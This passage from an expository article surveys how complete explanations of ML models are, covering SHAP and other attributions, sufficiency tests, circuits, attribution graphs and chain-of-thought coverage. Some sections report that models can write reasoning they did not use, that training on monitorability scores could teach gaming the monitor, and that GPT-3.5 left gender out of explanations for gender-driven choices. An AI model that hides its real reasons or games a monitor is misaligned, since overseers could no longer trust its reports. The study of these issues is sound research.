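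Bilodeau and colleagues apply this to two common tasks: recourse, where a person needs to know whether to increase or decrease a feature to get a better output, and finding spurious features, such as a watermark in an X-ray that affects a diagnosis. They also cite a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The theorem does not support that inference, because an attribution of zero is compatible with a strong local effect.

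A worst-case result may not apply to the models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They took 20 test examples per dataset, moved features by up to 10% of their range, and compared the model's real response with what a user would infer from the attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, the plain gradient and related local methods sometimes did much better, although they are not complete. On images, every method was close to guessing.

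These experiments give good reason to think the theorem matters beyond contrived models. But both tasks involve small changes to one feature, and a method that compares the input with a distant reference is poorly suited to measuring their effects, so the experiments don't show that attributions are uninformative about everything.

They propose testing the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters near the applicant's values, one changes it many times, runs the model each time, and checks whether the output changes. The test never reports an effect that doesn't exist, and the chance of missing a real one shrinks with every run, provided there is a limit on how fast the output can change. In their example, ten pixels may contain a watermark, and the user wants to know whether changing them by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. Detecting over 90% of the models where it can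 takes about 20,000 runs, and this number grows exponentially with the number of features changed together. A single question about a single feature takes very little computation, since a lender can enter 42,000 instead of 40,000 and read off the score.

### What complete attributions can still support

Attributions remain popular. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods, and 70.6% had used feature attribution. 52.9% chose a method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29.4% partly because it was backed by rigorous research. 44.1% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Checking the sum is easy, but f and g both pass that check.

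Attributions are best justified when the question is how to divide a total. Economists use close relatives of both methods to divide the cost of a joint project among its participants, and shares that didn't add up to the bill would be useless. The insurer's premium is similar. Sarpong and Commey argue that attribution methods fail when people use them to answer questions they weren't designed for, and treating a share as a prediction is a good example.

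Attributions can also provide leads for someone who can follow them up. In a network that predicted the activity of molecules, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms had identical attributions although their neighbours differed. This oddity prompted them to inspect the architecture, and they found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

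People who cannot look inside a model may learn nothing from an explanation unless they already know something about the model. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if knowing it along with the prediction narrows down what the model could output for other cases more than knowing the prediction alone. For decision trees, which classify inputs through a series of simple questions, SHAP is informative if there is a known limit on the number of questions in a row. Without a known limit, SHAP is uninformative even if the user has values for many cases, because a deep enough tree can produce the same values while giving any outputs for any finite list of other cases.

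The toy lender is the favourable case, because an applicant who knows that the model is linear can recover its weights by dividing each attribution by the distance from the reference. The weights are −2/−1 = 2 for income, −3/1 = −3 for missed payments and −1/−10 = 0.1 for age. With these and the score of 8, the applicant can work out the score for any other record. If the applicant didn't know that the model was linear, the same three attributions could also have come from the second lender's model.

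Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations need to come with extra information, such as how complex or stable the model is. They consider explanations without it acceptable for exploring data or debugging code, but not where people's rights or safety depend on them. Bilodeau and colleagues had argued that completeness, a requirement about sums, is poorly suited to questions about changes. But Günther and colleagues find that gradients, which need not add up to anything, are also uninformative when a model's slope can change arbitrarily fast, so dropping completeness would not be enough. Their standard is strict, however, because an explanation counts as informative only if it excludes some behaviour with certainty. Someone with good reason to expect a fairly smooth model might learn more, but Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic conclusions to future work.

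Scientists often average the size of a feature's SHAP values over a dataset and drop the features with small averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this can remove a feature the model depends on. They construct a model with two features and data that lie on a ring. The first feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of the ring, yet the output clearly depends on that feature. This can happen because SHAP also runs the model on combinations of feature values that never occur in the data, and the outputs there can cancel the feature's effect.

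They solve this by shuffling each column of the data table separately before computing the SHAP values, so that the unusual combinations count as well. A small average then guarantees that some model without the feature comes close to the original. With d features, outputs between 0 and 1, and an average of at most ε, the mean squared difference between the two models is below d²ε. The guarantee also holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular approximation, apart from a sampling error. The bound is rather loose, though. With ten features and an average of 0.0001, it is 0.01, which allows a typical difference of 0.1. The difference is also measured on the shuffled data, in which realistic cases may be rare.

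*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP and integrated gradients with direct interventions on features inside a language model, much as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Most of the apparent links between attributions and causal effects disappeared after statistical correction. Attribution methods that agreed with one another were no more likely to agree with the interventions. For individual inputs, the attributions kept some advantage in identifying the direction of a feature's effect, but averaging over inputs eliminated it. The attributions also detected inserted sentiment far more often than chance would predict, but they could not locate what the researchers had deleted.

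## Completeness as sufficiency and coverage

A refused applicant can receive attributions that add up to the whole gap and still not know which facts in the application were enough to cause the refusal. Other definitions of completeness address this by counting an explanation as complete if what it names is enough to reproduce what the model does. Researchers have applied this idea to input features, rules, concepts, parts of a network and written reasoning.

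### Keeping or removing the named features

The preservation check keeps the features that an explanation names, replaces all the others with reference values, and passes if the decision stays the same. The deletion check replaces the named features, keeps the others, and passes if the decision changes. Both checks are yes-or-no versions of the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests for fidelity.

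Suppose the toy lender explains its refusal by the missed payment alone, and the reference is again a 40-year-old who earns 50,000 and has missed no payments. Without the missed payment, the applicant would score 8 + 3 = 11 and get the loan, so the explanation passes the deletion check. But someone with the missed payment and the reference income and age scores 10 − 3 + 4 = 11 and also gets the loan, so the explanation fails the preservation check. The missed payment was necessary for the refusal but not sufficient. An explanation that names both the income and the missed payment passes both checks.

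A feature can also be enough for a decision even if removing it wouldn't change that decision. Another 30-year-old earns 20,000 and has missed three payments. The income is enough for a refusal by itself (4 + 4 = 8), and so are the missed payments (10 − 9 + 4 = 5). Removing either one leaves the other, so the lender still refuses. Someone who ran only the deletion check on each feature would conclude that neither mattered.

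Both checks depend on the replacement values. If the reference applicant earned 44,000 instead of 50,000, the missed payment alone would be enough, because the score would be 8.8 − 3 + 4 = 9.8. Neural networks add another difficulty, because a photograph with most of its pixels greyed out, or a sentence with most of its words missing, is unlike anything in the training data. If the decision changes, the named features may have been insufficient, or the network may respond erratically to such inputs. Replacement values taken from real cases look more natural individually, but together they can describe an impossible applicant, such as a 19-year-old with twenty years of credit history.

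One solution is to use only real inputs. Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) do this with a measure described on the website of VXAI, the framework that Dembinsky and colleagues developed at the German research centre DFKI. The measure groups inputs whose explanations are the same or sufficiently similar and computes the share that get the same prediction. If 40 applicants receive the explanation "low income and a missed payment" and the lender refuses 38 of them, the score is 95%. The measure is uninformative for very specific explanations, since an explanation that only one person receives automatically scores 100%.

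### Rules and their coverage

Formal work on explanations sets a much stricter standard than the preservation check, which tries only one set of replacement values. A set of features S is sufficient for the decision on input x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every possible input x′ that has the same values as x on S

A sufficient reason is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. Income and the missed payment passed the preservation check for the first applicant, but they are not a sufficient reason, because a 50-year-old with the same income and one missed payment would score exactly 10 and get the loan. Fixing any other pair of features also allows an approval, so the only sufficient reason is the complete application, which is not a useful explanation. The result depends on which inputs count as possible. If the lender served only people under 50, income and the missed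 payment would be a sufficient reason.

Rules that use ranges are more informative than exact values. The lender's rule for people under 50 who earn 40,000 or less and have missed a payment has no exceptions, because their scores always stay below 8 − 3 + 5 = 10. Two numbers describe how good a rule is:

- Precision is the share of the cases meeting its conditions that get the stated decision.
- Coverage is the share of all cases that meet its conditions.

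Suppose 30 of 1,000 applicants meet the three conditions. The rule has 100% precision and 3% coverage. Dropping the age condition might add 20 older applicants, of whom the lender refused 15. Coverage would rise to 5%, and precision would fall to 90% (45 of 50).

Precision is easy to get without coverage. A rule that listed the applicant's exact income, age, payment record and shoe size would be perfectly precise but apply to only one person. Low coverage can therefore indicate that a rule contains irrelevant conditions, although some decisions do have rare causes.

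A line of algebra proves that the rule has no exceptions for the toy lender, but testers of a large neural network usually have to rely on a sample of cases. If 300 randomly drawn cases that meet the conditions all get a refusal, the tester can be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than about 1% of such cases. This result is weaker than a sufficient reason, and it holds only for the population sampled.

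### Concepts that recover the model's accuracy

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a way to measure whether a set of concepts is enough to recover a model's predictions. They cut the network at an internal layer, where the input has become a long list of numbers called activations, and represent each concept as a direction in the space of such lists. Every part of an input, such as an image patch or ten consecutive words, gets a score for how closely it matches each concept. A small additional network tries to rebuild the activations from these scores alone, and the rest of the original network turns the rebuilt activations into a prediction. The completeness score is

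completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the model − chance)

If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time, guessing is right 50% of the time, and predictions from the concepts alone are right 86% of the time, the completeness score is (0.86 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50) = 0.8.

A set of concepts can have a completeness score of 0 even if it lacks only one concept. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that answers yes when an odd number of its concepts are present, where each concept is present half the time. Someone who knows whether each concept but one is present can still only guess the answer, so the score is 0 until the last concept is added, which raises it to 1.

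On film reviews, Yeh and colleagues found four concepts with a completeness score of 0.97 for a model that was 90% accurate. The concepts alone therefore gave an accuracy of about 89%. Two of them corresponded mostly to negative phrases and two mostly to positive ones. When they added phrases typical of one concept to the end of every review, the model's average score changed from 0.516 to 0.103, 0.364, 0.594 or 0.678, depending on the concept. In a test with artificial images, only five of fifteen shapes affected the correct answer. People shown this method's concepts identified all five, compared with an average of 2.75 to 3.9 for the other methods.

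The formula compares two accuracies, so it doesn't measure whether the concepts and the model agree on individual cases. If the model is wrong about 5% of cases and predictions from the concepts are wrong about a different 5%, the score is a perfect 1, although the two sets of predictions disagree on 10% of cases.

In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) measure completeness by the typical difference between the model's outputs and the best reconstruction of them from the concepts. They show how to bound that difference. Suppose a decoder rebuilds the activations from the concepts with a typical error of 0.02, and the rest of the network can magnify a change in the activations at most fivefold. Then the reconstructed outputs are typically off by no more than 0.1. However, a large error in the activations doesn't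 prove the concepts incomplete, because whatever the decoder failed to rebuild may not affect the outputs.

Both measures allow any sufficiently good reconstruction, so they show that the concepts contain the necessary information, but not that the model uses it the way the reconstruction does. The concepts also don't have to make sense to people. Yeh and colleagues point out that a high score for incoherent concepts may mean that the model relies on something hard to explain.

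### Parts of a network

An explanation can also name the internal components that produce a behaviour, together called a circuit. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for one in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Each test sentence introduces two people, such as Mary and John on a trip to a shop, and stops after words like "John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". They measured performance by F, the model's raw score for the correct name minus its raw score for the other name, averaged over many sentences. F is 3.56 for the full model.

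They found a circuit of 26 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. In a preservation check on this part of the network, with all other heads switched off, the circuit scored within 0.46 of the full model, reaching 87% of its performance.

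Switching off a head raises the same problem as greying out pixels. Wang and colleagues first tried setting its output to zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later parts of the network may rely on the head's average output. They instead replaced the output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the information about who gave what to whom but keeps the grammar. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates how much the choice can matter with a component whose output is constant but not zero. Setting that output to zero would probably ruin the circuit's score, while replacing it with the component's output on another input would leave the score very good.

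A circuit can pass the preservation check and still be only half the story. Wang and colleagues imagine a model M with two identical circuits, either of which can do the whole task. Naming one of them is enough to reproduce the performance but leaves out the other. They therefore require that a proposed circuit C and the full model react alike when the same parts are missing from both. For every subset K of the circuit,

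|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. In the imagined case, let K be the whole of the first circuit. The explanation then has nothing left, while the model carries on with the second circuit, and the difference is large.

GPT-2 small contains this kind of redundancy. When researchers switched off all the heads that normally copy the name, performance fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to their circuit. A simpler circuit without the backups came within 0.1 of the full model's performance, closer than the circuit with them, so a preservation check alone would have favoured it. But removing random subsets or whole groups of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

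Even the fuller circuit failed the hardest version of the test. Its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test easily. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small differences. But when Wang and colleagues built subsets step by step to maximize the difference, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the full model's performance. These subsets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers couldn't say what the heads had in common. They also left the network's other main components, the MLP layers that process each position separately, switched on throughout, so the circuit only partly explains the attention heads and doesn't cover the MLPs.

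*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) addresses redundancy by combining two interventions. One corrupts a component in an otherwise normal run, which corresponds to deletion, and the other restores a component in an otherwise corrupted run, which corresponds to preservation. If two components are both needed, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If either is enough, corrupting only one leaves the behaviour intact, and restoring only one brings it back, as with the applicant who has two sufficient grounds for refusal. The paper calls this either-is-enough arrangement an OR gate and finds that such gates typically link backup paths.

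### The unexplained share of an attribution graph

More recently, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced the computation behind single outputs of much larger models in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a substitute for a model's MLP layers, made up of millions of features, only a few of which are active at any time. Many of the features correspond to something people recognise, such as "Copenhagen" or "say a word that starts with D". An attribution graph shows how the features influence one another and the output on one prompt. The substitute is imperfect, so the graph also contains error nodes that represent what the features failed to reproduce.

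Error nodes make the unexplained share measurable. Ignoring signs, one scales the influences on each node so that they add up to 1, and a path's weight is the product of the influences along it. Two scores follow, for which Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, give exact formulas:

- The replacement score is the share of the total path weight reaching the output that comes from the words of the prompt and not from error nodes.
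- The completeness score is Σ Bᵥfᵥ / Σ Bᵥ, where fᵥ is the share of node v's input that doesn't come from error nodes and Bᵥ is the node's influence on the output. The output itself counts with a weight of 1.

A word might influence one internal feature, which influences a second, which influences the output. If 10% of the influence at each of these three steps comes from an error node, the completeness score is 0.9, because each node is 90% explained. The replacement score is only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73, because the errors compound across the steps.

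Zhuo and colleagues' best system had an average completeness score of 0.902 and an average replacement score of 0.617 over 100 prompts to the language model Qwen3-8B-Base. It therefore accounted for about 90% of the input to the important nodes, but 38% of the influence on the output still started from something unexplained. The replacement score is usually more informative. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, two kinds of substitute had similar completeness scores, 0.80 and 0.78, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37.

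A higher replacement score doesn't always mean a more accurate substitute. Of the four systems Zhuo and colleagues compared, the one that reproduced the MLP outputs least accurately had the second-highest replacement score. They attribute this to its having more active internal features (452 per word or word fragment, against 360 for the best system), which gave the graph more paths that avoid error nodes.

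These scores are for full graphs, which are far too large to read. Ameisen and colleagues remove the less influential nodes and count them as errors. In one example, cutting a graph from 236 nodes to 55 reduced its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70. Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring such graphs, has a stricter variant. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), this variant counts only the internal features that someone has grouped, so anything still ungrouped lowers the score.

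Some gaps don't show up in the scores. The method takes as given which earlier words the model attends to. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to an internal feature that was active on the correct option, but it showed nothing about how the model had recognised that option as correct. No error node marks this omission, because the substitute doesn't try to reproduce attention.

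The substitute model may also work differently from the original. Error nodes correct its mistakes on the prompt under study, so its output there matches the original's. Without those corrections, the largest substitute for an 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original on only half of the test prompts. The researchers therefore treat the graphs as hypotheses and check them by changing internal features in the original model.

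### Written reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and this text can also be more or less complete. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score it from 0 to 4 on two scales. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question can follow the text. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning that this person would need to reach the same answer. Their examples concern a question in English about the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4:

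| Written reasoning | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names the Pythagorean theorem and does all the arithmetic | 4 | 4 |
| Does the arithmetic without mentioning the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| Says only that it must compute the square root of 25 | 4 | 2 |
| Gives the complete reasoning in German | 0 | 4 |
| Consists of gibberish | 0 | 0 |

Digressions do not lower the coverage score. A text that contains the full derivation and then adds an invented law of triangles still scores 4, as long as its final answer is correct.

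Another language model scores the reasoning for legibility and coverage. Emmons and colleagues include only correct answers to hard questions, because a model may not need written reasoning for an easy question, and any it writes may be an afterthought. Across five models from 2025, average coverage scores ranged from 95% of the maximum for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and average legibility scores ranged from 97% to almost 100%. The lapses included unacknowledged guesses at a crucial step and solutions that appeared nowhere in the reasoning. Newer models solve more problems without visible reasoning, which lowers coverage.

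Those high percentages deserve some caution. Emmons and colleagues confirmed that their scorer gave lower marks when they deleted paragraphs or important steps. But Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, found that language models rate incomplete reasoning too generously. They removed some of the middle steps from 450 mathematical solutions in which people had marked every step as correct, then had three models rate the coverage on the same scale of 0 to 4.

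| Middle steps removed | Reference score | Scores from the three models |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.75 to 3.90 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.63 to 3.86 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.26 to 3.67 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.91 to 3.29 |

The reference scores also come from a language model, GPT-4.1, which in this case could see the original solution and the missing steps. They are a rough standard, and Mittal and Arike acknowledge that they may favour models similar to GPT-4.1. Still, when a tenth of the middle steps were missing, all three models gave the solutions 94% to 98% of the maximum score, similar to the averages Emmons and colleagues report for intact reasoning. The scorers and prompts differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a score in the high nineties is weak evidence that nothing important is missing. A drop in score between two versions of a model, both scored in the same way, is more informative.

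Training can cause such a drop. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) found that training a model only for correct answers lowered its legibility score by 2.1 points out of 100. Training it only for faithful reasoning raised the score by 1.5 points. Emmons and colleagues nevertheless advise against training models on the scores themselves, since a model could learn to score well without becoming easier to monitor.

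Coverage also differs from fidelity. A model could recall an answer from its training data and then write a flawless proof of it. The proof would get full marks for coverage because a reader can follow it to the answer, even though the model didn't use it to reach that answer. Emmons and colleagues chose hard questions partly to make this less likely, but that safeguard weakens as models need less written reasoning to solve them.

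### What each measure certifies

The measures differ in what they try to reproduce and in how widely the result holds.

| Measure | What a perfect result certifies |
|---|---|
| Preservation check | The named features give the same decision with one choice of replacement values |
| Deletion check | The decision changes when those values replace the named features |
| Sufficient reason | The named features give the same decision whatever the others are |
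| Precision and coverage of a rule | The rule has no exceptions and applies to every case in a given population |
| Concept completeness | The concepts contain enough information to match the model's accuracy |
| Removing subsets of a circuit | The circuit and the model perform equally well whichever of the circuit's parts are missing |
| Replacement score of a graph | No influence on this output comes from error nodes |
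| Coverage of written reasoning | A reader can get from the question to the answer using the text alone |

Which of these matters depends on what the explanation is for. A student learning to solve a problem needs written reasoning with high coverage, and it makes little difference whether the model solved the problem the same way. A developer who wants to remove a behaviour by disabling the responsible components needs the test with subsets. A developer who ran only a preservation check might disable the whole circuit and find that a backup has taken over.

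## How much to tell a person

The toy lender's refusal has three attributions: −3 for the missed payment, −2 for income and −1 for age. Their absolute values add up to 6, so an explanation that names only the missed payment covers 50% of the total. Naming income as well raises this to 83%. Three attributions are easy to take in, but a lender with 300 features would have to decide how many to name, because each extra feature makes the explanation more complete and harder to read.

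### Measuring brevity

The usual measure of brevity, or compactness, is size. Researchers measure an attribution by its number of features, a decision tree by its depth or number of nodes, and a text by its number of words. Dembinsky and colleagues also list file size in bytes, which works for any format. The size of a counterfactual is how much has to change, so "with an income of 50,000" counts as one feature. Nauta and colleagues add redundancy, the overlap of information within an explanation. If one rule covers refused applicants under 50 and another covers those under 40, the second adds nothing. Removing it shortens the explanation without making it less complete, which is rarely possible when cutting features.

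Counting features requires a threshold below which an attribution is too small to count. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, avoid the threshold by measuring how widely the total is spread. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total, ignoring signs,

complexity = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Complexity is 0 if one feature has the whole total and ln n if n features share it equally. The loan shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which give 1.01, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three features. An attribution over 101 features in which one has 90% of the total and the others have 0.1% each has a complexity of only 0.79, so by this formula it is simpler than the applicant's three numbers. Subhash and colleagues warn that the formula may not match how people think of complexity.

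They also describe effective complexity, the smallest number of top features that must stay in place to keep the model's expected loss within a set tolerance. If the decision only has to stay the same, the loan refusal has an effective complexity of two, because income and the missed payment together are enough to preserve it. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of models that read documents, still uses both measures. Neither measure involves a reader, so they can't show how much detail a person can use.

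### The fullest explanations of a music recommender

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) varied the detail in explanations and studied what people learned. They built a working music recommender. It found the 15 listeners, out of about 200,000, whose taste was closest to the participant's, and picked 20 artists they listened to. It then chose songs by those artists using 100 decision trees, each predicting whether the participant would like a song.

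The 17 participants were aged 19 to 34 and had no background in computer science. They listened to up to eight recommended songs with explanations on paper, and after each song a researcher asked why they thought the system had recommended it. Kulesza and colleagues varied soundness (fidelity) and completeness (how much of the system the explanation described) separately:

| Soundness | Completeness | Explanation of the song | Other information |
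|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | A sample of the real trees | 15 similar listeners, the system's certainty, an overview of the whole process |
| Medium | Medium | One tree that approximated the 100 | 10 similar listeners, certainty |
| High | Low | A sample of the real trees | 5 similar listeners |
| Low | High | A rule with a single feature | 15 similar listeners, certainty, overview |

Everyone also received a full list of the song features the system could use. To score a participant's mental model, the researchers counted the correct statements from the session and a final questionnaire, subtracted the incorrect ones, and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10. For example, it was correct to say that a combination of features determined the choice of song, and incorrect to mention a feature the system didn't use.

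Participants with the fullest and most faithful explanations got three of the top four scores (the best was 8.4), and most of the medium group were near the bottom. Kulesza and colleagues had expected the medium explanations to do best and the fullest ones to overwhelm people. Explanations with high soundness but low completeness also produced some of the worst scores. The two groups who saw the real trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail about twice as often as the others. They seemed to concentrate on the sheets showing the trees and gave the other sheets less attention.

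Participants with complete but unsound explanations had the second-highest average score and thought the effort most worthwhile, but they trusted the explanations least. One couldn't understand why loudness kept appearing on the sheets. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that if users won't make the effort a full and faithful explanation requires, designers should reduce soundness before completeness. That may be tolerable for songs, but a refused borrower who received a one-feature approximation could spend months correcting the wrong thing.

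The study is too small to settle much. Three groups had four members and the medium group had five, so one unusually attentive person could change the ranking. The scoring also somewhat favoured fuller explanations, because it rewarded knowledge of a process that only the two high-completeness groups saw in full. Participants spent up to two hours on a recommender while a researcher questioned them, which few people would do outside a laboratory.

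### Larger experiments on apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two features, bathrooms and floor area, or eight. Some participants saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and others saw only its output. The apartments and the model's predictions were the same for everyone, so only the presentation could account for differences between groups.

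People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. The formula could be both short and complete only because the model was so small. People who saw all eight coefficients were the worst, behind even those who saw no formula. People who saw the two-feature formula did not follow the model more closely than people whose eight-feature model was hidden, although doing so would have helped most of them price ordinary apartments more accurately.

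The most important result concerned an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where participants made their own estimates before they saw the model. In the fourth, it reappeared among people who weren't warned about the apartment's unusual layout, but almost disappeared among people who were. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think seeing the formula overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the odd layout.

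Length alone can't explain this effect, because even the two-feature formula produced it. Any detail about the model may draw attention away from the case. The results also conflict less with those of Kulesza and colleagues than they appear to, since a person can understand how a system works and still miss its mistakes. The setting probably matters too. The apartment experiments used online workers who were paid between $1 and $2.50, and no researcher asked them to explain each prediction.

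More recent work supports this caution about extra detail. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that people overrode wrong AI advice less often when the advice was broken down by type of input. Adding written explanations did not measurably reduce overriding, and it increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the form of the advice. But the explanations didn't help people tell correct advice from incorrect. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), completeness helped predict how satisfied people were with counterfactuals, and complexity was largely unrelated to the other ratings. But satisfaction is a poor guide to understanding. *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020) cites a study in which long, confident explanations were more persuasive, which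 is a problem when the advice is wrong.

One compromise is to start with a short explanation and provide more on request. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's internals until the user asks for them. *Better Together?* (2024) tried explanations with several levels of detail, and some participants said the information most critical to them was in the third level. Many readers will never go past the first level, so the designer's choice of what to put there still determines what they see.

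### What makes an explanation seem incomplete

People would need some sense of what an explanation is missing before they asked for more. In *How people detect incomplete explanations*, Korman and Khemlani start from the old philosophical point that no causal explanation is complete, because one can always ask what caused the cause. Yet people find some explanations more complete than others. Korman and Khemlani propose that an explanation seems complete when it fits into a single imagined sequence of events.

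They tested this with invented cases, such as a factory device called a Zindo. Some explanations were chains: releasing a valve makes the Zindo engage a pump, which makes it narrow an aperture. Others had one cause with two effects, or two causes with one effect. In the second experiment, 50 people rated completeness from 1 to 5. Chains averaged 3.26, compared with 2.64 for one cause with two effects and 2.83 for two causes with one effect. A later paper, summarised in *New theory on explanatory completeness*, reports that people also preferred connected explanations to ones with a gap between the causes.

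Alternatively, people may have rated the chains higher simply because they like to know more of the history, and only the chains trace the outcome back two steps. In the first experiment, single-step explanations averaged 2.71, much lower than two-step chains (3.56) and not reliably different from the unconnected explanations.

On either reading, people judge an explanation's completeness largely by its coherence. This puts feature attributions at a disadvantage, because they list separate causes of one outcome. It also means that a coherent explanation can seem complete while leaving out a lot. "The missed payment took your score below 10, and the lender refuses scores below 10" is a causal chain, and many applicants would probably find it more complete than the list of three attributions, although it mentions only half of the total.

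### The case for giving up completeness

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) argues that when an explanation is meant to help people judge whether a decision was justified, it is often right to leave out some of the model's inner workings to make the explanation intelligible.

If a council bans tall buildings, residents would learn far more from the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority than from scans of the members' brains during the debate. Zerilli points out that machines now make decisions that officials used to make, and that a neural network's workings, like a brain's, are too complex for anyone to follow. Unless there is a special reason to treat them differently, we should accept the same kind of explanation from machines as from officials.

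Zerilli requires an explanation to have predictive accuracy as well as brevity, because a short explanation could be invented. Someone who knows the stated reasons should be able to predict the system's other decisions at least as well as we can predict officials' decisions from the reasons they give. One image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. Someone who learns this has enough reason to reject its classifications, even if they know nothing about its layers and weights.

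This is a convincing case against demanding every internal detail, but a weaker defence of leaving out factors. Zerilli mentions a tool for predicting reoffending that used 137 variables, though researchers could predict its scores from age and number of previous convictions. Zerilli also imagines a tool that counts a sibling's conviction for union picketing against a prisoner. If few prisoners had such a sibling, an explanation that cited only age and previous convictions would still predict nearly every score. The prisoner treated unfairly would then receive a short, highly predictive explanation that left out the grounds for an appeal. To catch this, a tester would have to check the explanation's predictions on variations of that prisoner's case, including one without the sibling's conviction.

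Knowing what share of the total an explanation covers doesn't solve the problem either. Income and the missed payment cover 83% of the loan attributions, but if the law forbade lenders to use age, the remaining 17% would matter most.

Zerilli accepts that if many features contribute about equally, a short list will predict badly and a full list will be unreadable. Zerilli also accepts that people need deeper explanations to repair malfunctions or make sense of strange correlations, such as one between asthma and recovery from pneumonia that probably arose because asthmatics received more aggressive treatment.

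Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, go further and favour "contextual plausibility over exhaustive algorithmic detail where appropriate". They acknowledge that keeping such explanations faithful is a problem. Zerilli's requirement of predictive accuracy at least offers a check that plausibility lacks.

### When an omission becomes a misdescription

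Leaving something out lowers completeness, and saying something false lowers fidelity. In the music study, showing five similar listeners instead of 15 was an omission, while replacing 100 trees with a one-feature rule was a misdescription. Statements about the loan can be equally incomplete and differ in fidelity:

| Statement to the applicant | Share of the total covered | True of the model? |
|---|---|---|
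| "The missed payment counted against you." | 50% | Yes |
| "The missed payment counted most." | 50% | Yes, given the reference |
| "Only the missed payment counted." | 50% | No |

People may read the first statement as the third. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, argue that explanations "imply by omission" that unmentioned factors had no influence. They asked GPT-3.5, an older language model, which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a man of 54 or a woman of 26. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, in 70% of trials. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender. Every sentence in them might be true, but an employer who read them would conclude that gender had played no part.

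To measure fidelity, Matton and colleagues estimate how much changing each concept in a question alters the model's answers, and how often the explanations present that concept as an influence. They define fidelity as the correlation between the two, so omitting a strong influence lowers the score, as does citing an irrelevant concept.

Many omissions are harmless. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2024) gives the example that Bert is wearing shorts because he is in Malta. The speaker leaves out that Malta is warm, and the listener fills it in. An omission becomes a misdescription when a factor mattered but the listener can reasonably infer from its absence that it didn't. Whether that inference is reasonable depends on the wording. A list of "the three most important reasons" implies that everything else mattered less, but a list of "some reasons"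 doesn't.

People don't always draw such conclusions from what an explanation omits. Every participant in the music study at some point thought the recommender had information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had the complete list of features. It is safer to state what an explanation leaves out: "These two factors account for 83% of the difference, and your age accounts for the rest."

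### Omissions in explanations written by language models

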